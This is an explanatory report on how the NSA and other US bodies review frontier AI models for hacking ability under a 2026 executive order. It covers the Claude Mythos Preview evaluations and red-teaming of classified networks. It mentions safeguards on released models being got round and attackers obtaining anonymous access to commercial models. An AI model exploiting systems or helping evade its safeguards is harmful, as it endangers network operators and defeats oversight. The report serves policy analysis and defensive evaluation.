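# Intelligence agencies and the review of AI models: precedents from other technologies, and the arguments over a larger role

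## What intelligence agencies do, and how AI models came before them

An intelligence agency, or security service, is a state body that gathers secret information or counters foreign spying. Over the past half-century, these agencies have tested commercial computers, helped shape encryption standards, and pressed for limits on what scientists publish and what companies export. In June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic-spying agency, responsible for deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should ask to examine them before release. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier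 models.

### The dual mission

The NSA mainly does signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and other electronic signals and extracting information from them, often by breaking codes. It works under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential directive on intelligence, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which lets it compel American service providers to help, supervised by a special court. Its legitimate targets are foreign powers, organisations and persons, and international terrorists. It is also a combat support agency of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War.

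On a page archived in 2008, the NSA described its "two national missions" as reading the secret communications of foreign adversaries and protecting the systems that matter to American security. Giving one agency the job of both breaking into foreign systems and protecting domestic ones is called the dual mission. The argument for combining them is that people who break codes for a living know best what makes a code hard to break.

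An intelligence agency faces a difficult choice whenever it finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Suppose the flaw is in an operating system that both American hospitals and a foreign ministry run. If the agency tells the manufacturer, everyone gets the fix, including the foreign ministry. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy, but the hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. This choice came up less often when the two sides used different equipment, but it comes up all the time now that most of the world runs the same commercial software.

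The protective half of the NSA's work mainly covers "national security systems", roughly the government's classified and military networks, and the companies that supply the armed forces. Other organizations are mostly responsible for protecting civilian agencies and ordinary businesses. The protective half is also not strictly separate from the other half, since the NSA lists "combined defense/offence operations" among the core functions of its cybersecurity arm.

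Britain's equivalent is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). The law gives it both tasks, to monitor or interfere with signals and the equipment that produces them, and to advise on cryptography and protecting information. Its public-facing defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies and helps manage incidents. GCHQ also supplies staff to the National Cyber Force, a joint unit with the Ministry of Defence and the foreign intelligence service. The unit's *About us* page describes its work as "offensive cyber effects operations". A British company that takes advice from the Centre is therefore dealing indirectly with an organisation that also breaks into computers.

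### What it means to evaluate a model

Model evaluation means running planned tests on an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Some tests measure capability, for example by setting the model a hacking puzzle and counting how often it succeeds. Others measure safeguards, the training and filters that are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests, by trying to get round them. A mediocre model can have much weaker safeguards than a very capable one. Evaluators often report on both capability and safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the work of US government testers, found that the Chinese developer's models trailed American ones on performance and security. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the same testers, acknowledged that consistent practices for getting valid and reproducible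 results were only starting to appear.

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view. Testers who get no access before release have to use the commercial product, whose safeguards hide the limits of what the model can do. If a public chatbot refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns almost nothing about whether the model could have written it. Caps on the number of queries may also leave too few results for sound statistics.

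Serious testers want more access than an ordinary user account provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among the useful materials "helpful-only" models, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, and the ability to retrain a model for a specific test. Outsiders seldom get these. Most have only black-box access, and the developer decides whether to grant it.

A tester can also hold the model itself, meaning a copy of its trained parameters on the tester's own machines. The tester can then alter the model and run it without limits, and the company cannot see the questions, which matters a good deal to an agency whose questions are secret. But the copy could be stolen. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model once they are released, so the only special advantage a government can have is time with the model before then. British and American testers had a few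 days of this with a Chinese model in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after the model launched on 16 July and before its parameters were due to be released, by 27 July.

Officials do not always specify which of these arrangements they mean. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that this could mean using a model through a company's service, installing it inside a government system, or receiving it to test classified networks.

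### The bodies that recur

- The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Director of National Intelligence heads the American intelligence community, the group of agencies to which the NSA belongs.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations.
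- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and the like.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, administers export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals.
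- Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. It belongs to the science and technology ministry, as Digital Today noted, and not to GCHQ.

Some of the American bodies have new names but do the same work. CAISI was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to NIST. In September 2026, Trump ordered every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI's official page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NSA's AI Security Center, which protects AI systems in military and intelligence use, is now the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

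### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to put it on general release. Instead, as *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, seven other partners and more than 40 further organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers' models to match the model's hacking skill before long, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

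Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a sealed container with no internet connection, told the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read, run and debug the code. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked each report. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that could let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

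Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, but only twice in several hundred attempts did it turn them into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues had not trained Mythos Preview to do this, and they attributed the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer cannot keep the ability out of a model just by leaving hacking out of its training, and may not know the ability is there until someone tests for it.

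Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the documents, which would let it prove later that it had held them. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

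Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level puzzles, of a kind that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network, in which a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for Opus 4.6, a clear gain but less dramatic than the Firefox figures. The network had no defenders, and the model was given a way in and was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

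According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model did better, finishing that network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unbeaten network in three of ten. A review that tests one version may therefore be a poor guide to the version that customers eventually get.

The fullest independent assessment came in June from the research group Epoch AI. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure the building of exploits, and Epoch AI was much less sure of the model's lead in finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations had risen in April to 142 percent above their 2025 level,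 but Anthropic's credits had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, the exercise turned up a single minor vulnerability. The jump was therefore real but narrower than the first headlines suggested. The stronger evidence on exploits fits Anthropic's own later account, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which named exploit-building as a main reason for holding the model back.

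The announcement alarmed Washington. The administration had already been working on a testing framework, according to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), but the White House was now "scrambling" to understand what the model could do and what its own role should be. Access within the government was haphazard. The NSA and CAISI had the model that spring, but CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026) reported that the NSA would probably run classified tests under the order, which Trump signed on 2 June.

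This model is often confused with two later ones that have similar names. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Claude Fable 5 to its general customers. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed certain requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it suspended access for everyone. The government has since lifted the restriction. According to news reports at the time, officials and a company using the models had found a way round some of the safeguards. If those reports are right, the June dispute was about whether the safeguards held, rather than about capability, which had caused the alarm in April.

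### Whether to review, who reviews, and what binds

Arguments about these events often mix three questions: whether government should review AI models at all, whether intelligence agencies should do it, and whether the results should be binding. A person can answer yes to any one of them and no to the others.

The April episode supports both sides of the argument over whether to review AI models at all. Anthropic found the danger itself and held the model back without being ordered to, which suggests that developers can manage such dangers without mandatory review. But it was not required to do so, and a competitor with the same results could have released its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early review gives a better chance of catching vulnerabilities and abuse before release. It also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves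 gaps if major developers stay out, and that sensitive model details stored by the federal government would attract attackers.

Those who accept the need for review must still decide who should carry it out. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out to its clients that the American order gives the final decision to the director of an intelligence agency rather than to a civilian body such as NIST. Britain gave the testing of frontier models to its science ministry. The public evidence on Mythos Preview came from companies, benchmark builders and that British civilian institute, and Epoch AI lists no intelligence agency among the sources. This shows that civilians can do much of the work, but not that they can do all of it, because the measurement still missing in April was how the model would fare against a defended network, and signals intelligence agencies specialize in attacking those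 networks.

In May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only once developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration is a civilian regulator whose decisions are binding. The June order instead has an intelligence agency make the judgement, and it rules out any mandatory licence. Critics doubt that the arrangement is as voluntary as it looks. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label, which the NSA applies "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order attaches no duties to the label. The compulsion Anthropic faced ten days after the signing came from export law, which applied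 whether or not a company had volunteered for anything.

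## How the American review works, step by step

The review is based on Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The section gave officials 60 days to build a secret test of AI models' hacking ability and to work with AI developers to design a voluntary procedure for giving the government early access to models.

### Who builds the test and who decides

In the White House text, three departments share both jobs: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. The "classified benchmarking process" they build measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

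The same officials must determine the threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The next sentence gives the NSA its special role: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others in the Department of War. The wording is loose, because the only determination mentioned in the previous sentence is that of the threshold. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, and nobody in particular decides which models are over it. Defense One reads the sentence as letting the director designate individual models, as does most commentary.

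The Commerce Department is not on the second list. It advises on the design of the test through NIST, but the NSA director does not have to consult it before deciding.

### An invented model, from training to release

Suppose a company called Alder Labs finishes training a model, Heron, in February. It hopes to give Heron to a few banks and software firms on 1 May and to everyone else in June.

Alder first has to decide whether to approach the government. The order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" meets the definition, but does not require them to. Alder cannot work out the answer alone, because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". If Alder does not ask, it faces no penalty under the order, but the order does not stop the NSA from testing and designating Heron once it is on sale.

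If Alder does ask, **the order does not specify who runs the test**, only who builds and maintains it. It sets no deadline for an answer and leaves open whether the weeks spent on the assessment count towards the 30 days of access that may follow. It also does not specify which version to test, although a model can improve a lot between February and May, as Mythos Preview did between its two rounds of British testing.

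Now the NSA director designates Heron, and Alder thinks the finding is wrong, perhaps because the testers gave Heron tools that ordinary customers will not have. **The order provides no appeal of a disputed finding**, no second opinion and no duty to give reasons. The science adviser might side with Alder, but can only advise. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so Alder would need some other law to go to court. Alder will also want the label removed once ordinary models have caught up with Heron, but the order has no procedure for that.

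Alder may then offer the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". If that release is planned for 1 May, access could begin on 1 April. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as ending at the public release. The order does not set how long the partners have Heron before the public does, so the government's access could begin well over a month before the public launch. This might not delay Alder at all, if it would have spent April on its own final checks anyway. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders, but it does not specify the kind of access. Officials might send Heron questions through Alder's service, or they might receive a copy.

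Alder and the government also "collaborate" on choosing the partners. The stated purpose is to encourage secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and another part of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. Alder may prefer its biggest customers. **If the two sides disagree about a name, the order has no tie-breaker.**

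The access period ends on 30 April. The testers may not have finished, or they may have found that Heron can take over a simulated bank's network. **The order doesn't provide for an extension or an automatic approval**, and it sets no standard that Heron has to meet. Officials can ask Alder to wait, but Section 3 gives them no power to require it, because its last clause rules out reading the section as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

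That clause gives Alder only limited protection. It restricts what officials can do under Section 3, but Section 5 leaves all their other legal powers in place. The Commerce Department could still stop Heron with an export directive, as it stopped two Anthropic models in June.

### The contest in May

In early May the White House was considering several options, including a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to every new model but no power to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Trump eventually signed something close to this. The White House cyber office was also working on a framework that would make the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

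The Washington Post reported that month that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* described the planned order as a sign that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, though he wanted Commerce to have a role too.

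In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had seen the draft said that when intelligence agencies looked at earlier models, there was "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected the model to do. Officials now felt ready to take the model and test it themselves, the former official said.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, saying he did not like parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That draft gave the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition. The version Trump signed twelve days later allowed 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Sacks calling the cut "a game changer", because developers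 could now comply without delaying their releases. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". A comparison of the two texts mostly supports his view. The government still decides what counts as a covered model and still has a say in who gets it early. The only other notable change BGR found was that the order now routes the consultation with NIST through the Commerce Secretary, which brings a cabinet member into the discussion but gives Commerce no part in the NSA director's decision.

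### How voluntary is it?

Koopman objects that a developer can refuse access but not the label. This is correct as a reading of the text, since nothing in Section 3 makes designation depend on the developer's consent. In practice, however, the NSA needs a copy of the model to test it, and before release the developer usually has the only copies. A developer that keeps quiet can probably delay the label until launch, but not after. Because the label imposes no legal duties, it does harm only if it changes how officials, customers or investors treat the company.

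Several observers think developers would find it hard to refuse the review, even though it is formally voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement soft compliance, because a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model endangers national security. Her comments appear in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A legal commentary on Mondaq also expects that developers may find it hard to stay out, since doing so could harm their reputation and risk national security scrutiny. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as licensing in effect.

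Licensing in the strict sense would make it illegal to release a model without permission, and the order contains no such rule. The critics' best evidence is from June, when the government issued the export directive against Anthropic and also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. Officials approved those users one by one, as 高 recounts. Both episodes came before the voluntary procedure was ready. They raise a more serious concern than whether the procedure should be called a licence, because they suggest that a company that declined to take part could still be pressured in other ways.

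The administration argues that an informal scheme is faster. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, he wanted a flexible structure in which government and companies could exchange information and respond quickly to problems. Such a structure can keep up with new models better than a formal rule can, but it also lets officials change what they ask of a company without telling anyone else.

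### The August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The next day, the National Cyber Director's office went through the document with representatives of more than ten companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms among them. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish the framework.

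Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people at the briefings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account:

- The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and gives no clear definition of either.
- During the 30 days the models would be stored in high-security environments. Few government employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did.
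- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The definition is broader than the one in the order, which covers only hacking. If the account is accurate, officials could treat a model as covered because of some other danger. The storage rule suggests that the government expects to hold copies of at least some models. The preference for nearly finished models would help with the problem of Heron's versions, since the testers would see something close to what customers get. But it would leave Alder less time to fix whatever the testers found.

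Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that some people in the industry felt the briefings had given them little guidance, while others attributed the lack of guidance to a framework that would change with the technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without an invitation might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they had not seen.

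The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government sent only an index, which describes 30 records totalling 60 pages without revealing them.

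Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of the withheld records. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which is presumably the framework itself. Another is a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, three days after Trump called off the signing. The government cited that draft when asked for records of the framework's legal authority.

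The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information and warned of "grave damage to national security". But in August the White House official had told Axios that officials did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified, which seems to imply that the framework was not classified.

### Why open-weight models are outside it

The order applies to "AI models" and does not exempt open-weight ones. The framework added that exemption, and reportedly also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. On the day developers heard about the exemption, Cairncross was at a security conference promoting American open models, which he wanted to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had staff at the White House meeting, and its chief executive had met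 Trump the week before. The timing may be significant, but no published account shows that Nvidia obtained the exemption.

A practical reason to leave out open-weight models is that the review assumes a developer can release a model in stages and withdraw it if something goes wrong, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But that is also a reason to include them, since a warning could only do any good before release. If Heron were an open-weight model, the framework would not cover it, however well it could hack.

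Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models, and a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach them anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, naming two Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Government testers can still examine such models outside the scheme, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July. The exemption therefore matters most for American open models, and it may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models. The wording of the order would allow it.

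### The review in operation

The other 28 records on the index are the best documentary evidence that the government is using its new role. They are emails to AI companies, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, dated from 25 June to 17 September. Bot Mutiny reports that they identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release, and that the names came from confidential customer lists received by the National Cyber Director's office. So to choose partners jointly, a company apparently submits a list of its customers and the government clears some or all of them. If Alder disagreed with the government about a customer, it would probably lose. The earliest record predates the framework by five weeks. The index does not list the models involved, but that record's date fits the restricted release of GPT-5.6 at the end of June.

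Companies have confirmed some of this cooperation. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and officials worked closely with OpenAI before the general launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, as Forlini recounts.

Less is publicly known about the NSA's own part. When Kosiba, its deputy director, asked for "all the models" in August, he did not reveal whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. He also asked for far more than Section 3 provides, since it gives access only to covered models. His request fits better with a separate national security directive from June, which required defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The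 NSA can therefore obtain a model as a customer as well as through the review.

Responsibility above the agency has shifted too. In August, Cairncross shared the lead on AI oversight with the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries, according to 高. On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Cairncross left in November, and the Pentagon's chief information officer was reportedly due to stand in for him, according to Otto's *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (2026).

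Trump told the task force to coordinate federal AI policy and to consult companies, religious organisations, consumers and others. He did not mention the NSA's review. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The appointment nonetheless puts one intelligence official above the agency that designates models and at the head of the body that coordinates policy on them.

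On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a column for Axios, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He added that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of the government's approach overall. The column names no models, gives no dates and includes no official reply to this claim. The day before, the White House had circulated a statement from Clayton that praised the companies' cooperation over weaknesses in encryption but did not address rejected models.

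"Rejected" is an odd word here, because the review doesn't require developers to get approval. Officials may have asked developers to hold models back, and the developers may have agreed. Officials may also have used some other legal power, or threatened to. "Pulled back" would fit Anthropic's two models in June, but those were already on the market, and "several" usually means more than two. The claim rests for now on one columnist's unnamed sources. If it is right, some developers have already been in Alder's position on 30 April, with an unhappy government and no written rule about what happens next, and have decided not to go ahead with release.

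## What security services can test that others cannot

The case for giving the NSA a leading part in the review rests mainly on its expertise. Representative Jim Himes, who thought it would be "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access to models, made this argument at a Politico security conference in May 2026. He called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and wanted it to have "the most capable hacking tools", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

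Himes argued for early access, which is less than the June order gave the agency. He wanted officials "across the government" to look at the models and wanted the government to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Someone could accept his argument and still want a civilian body to decide which models are dangerous.

The National Cyber Director proposed a centre for evaluating models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". Supporters of a larger role for the agencies argue that the agencies know what real attackers can do, have secret networks to test models on, employ the right specialists, and can warn developers about foreign spies.

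### What attackers can already do

To work out how much danger a model adds, testers need both its score on a test of hacking ability and a baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the model. Evaluators call the difference uplift.

Suppose testers try Heron, Alder Labs' invented model, on a large set of simulated company networks, and it takes over 60 percent of them. The uplift depends on who gets hold of Heron:

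| Attacker | Networks it can take over now | With Heron | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | 10% | 60–70% | 50–60 points |
| Foreign intelligence service | 70% | 70–100% | 0–30 points |
| The same service, if testers wrongly put it at 30% | 30% | 60–90% | 30–60 points |

The ranges depend on how much Heron's successes overlap with the foreign service's. If Heron succeeds only on networks the service could already enter, the service gains nothing. If Heron succeeds on every network where the service fails, the service can now enter every network. If the two sets of successes are independent, both fail on 12 percent of the networks (0.3 × 0.4), so the service can enter 88 percent, a gain of 18 points.

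Any competent tester can measure Heron's 60 percent. Police and security firms investigate enough break-ins to make a fair guess at the gang's 10 percent. The foreign service's figure is much harder to find, because the service hides its best tools. To narrow the range of 0 to 30 points, a tester would also need to know which networks those tools work on. Outsiders who knew only about the discovered attacks could easily make the mistake in the last row and report a large uplift where there might be none.

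Success rates also don't measure how long the work takes. If the service takes a month on each network and Heron takes an afternoon, the model would be a great help even where the table shows no uplift. An agency that had watched the service at work might know how long it takes.

The NSA is well placed to learn such things. Even its cybersecurity directorate, which defends networks, also collects intelligence, as Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* explains. But the agency's information is not necessarily ready for a tester to use. David Imbordino, who heads the directorate, said in September that "volume has always been a problem" and that he hoped AI would speed up analysis that can take days or weeks.

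AI companies also know a lot about attackers, because attackers use their products. In May, Google described how state-backed hackers and criminals were getting anonymous access to the best commercial models. They registered accounts automatically, sent their traffic through relays and moved from one free trial to the next. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, an edition of a cybersecurity newsletter, Uren (2026) considered this the most important part of Google's report for national security. He wanted the government to bring the companies together to find out how often such groups get past the safeguards.

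The secret baseline therefore matters most when the worry is about foreign states. If releasing Heron would let ordinary criminals break into six times as many networks, that is a good reason for caution regardless of what a foreign service can do. The method of measuring uplift is also public. NIST has published a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA's classified benchmark uses a baseline, and a simple score might be enough to satisfy the order.

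### Mythos on classified networks

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the most striking public evidence for the agencies' usefulness. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, he said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking command.

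The remark spread quickly after The Economist cited it, and officials then qualified it. One told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays a later post on X by The Economist's defence editor, who wrote that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. By that account, the work was red-teaming of internal networks, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weak points before an enemy does.

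These corrections matter because finding a flaw is often much easier than using it, as Anthropic's Firefox tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. If the official who spoke to the Associated Press is right, Mythos may not have got into most of the systems in those first few hours.

The NSA more likely tested Mythos Preview than Mythos 5, though Warner's remarks could easily be read as referring to the later model. The official said the tests took place through Project Glasswing, which began in April with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke. Parts of the NSA also had Mythos 5, until the export restrictions cut some analysts off later in June.

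Nobody has published the number of systems, the definition of success, how much human hackers helped, whether the model started from outside the networks, or whether defenders were trying to stop it. Warner's "not in weeks" implies a comparison with human testers, but no figures for it are public, and neither is any comparison with other models on the same networks. In a letter urging the administration to lift the June restrictions, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". The signatories had reason to play down the difference because they wanted the policy changed. But if they were right, older or rival models might have found many of the same weaknesses, and the result could be due as much to weak security on the networks as to the model's skill.

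The exercise still supports the claim about networks, since nobody outside the government could have carried it out. The British institute had only simulated networks, while the NSA can try a model on real systems, with the forgotten accounts and odd configurations that simulations leave out. Defense One, relaying New York Times reporting, said that by August the agency was experimenting with Mythos against the defences of American military networks and assessing how well it found weaknesses in foreign ones.

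However, results from classified networks are a poor guide to the danger a model poses to other networks, because classified networks usually have few outside connections and stricter controls than a hospital or a bank. A bank with early access to a model can learn more about the risk to banks by testing its own systems.

The NSA also needed no power over releases to run the exercise. Its red teams got access to Mythos through Glasswing, a company programme that grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The episode is good evidence for Himes's argument that the agency should have early access, but it does little to show that its director should decide which models the government reviews.

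### Hackers, codebreakers and civilian testers

The NSA advertises its "deep technical expertise" and "hacker mindset", and it does have a real advantage. A specialist with a security clearance can compare a model's work with secret hacking tools and judge whether it is new. Codebreaking may be the clearest case. When AI systems began finding weaknesses in encryption in late 2026, the NSA was well placed to judge how urgent the problem was, because few organisations know as much about what foreign codebreakers can already do. The agency called for an immediate move to stronger encryption, a warning that Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, describes as rare.

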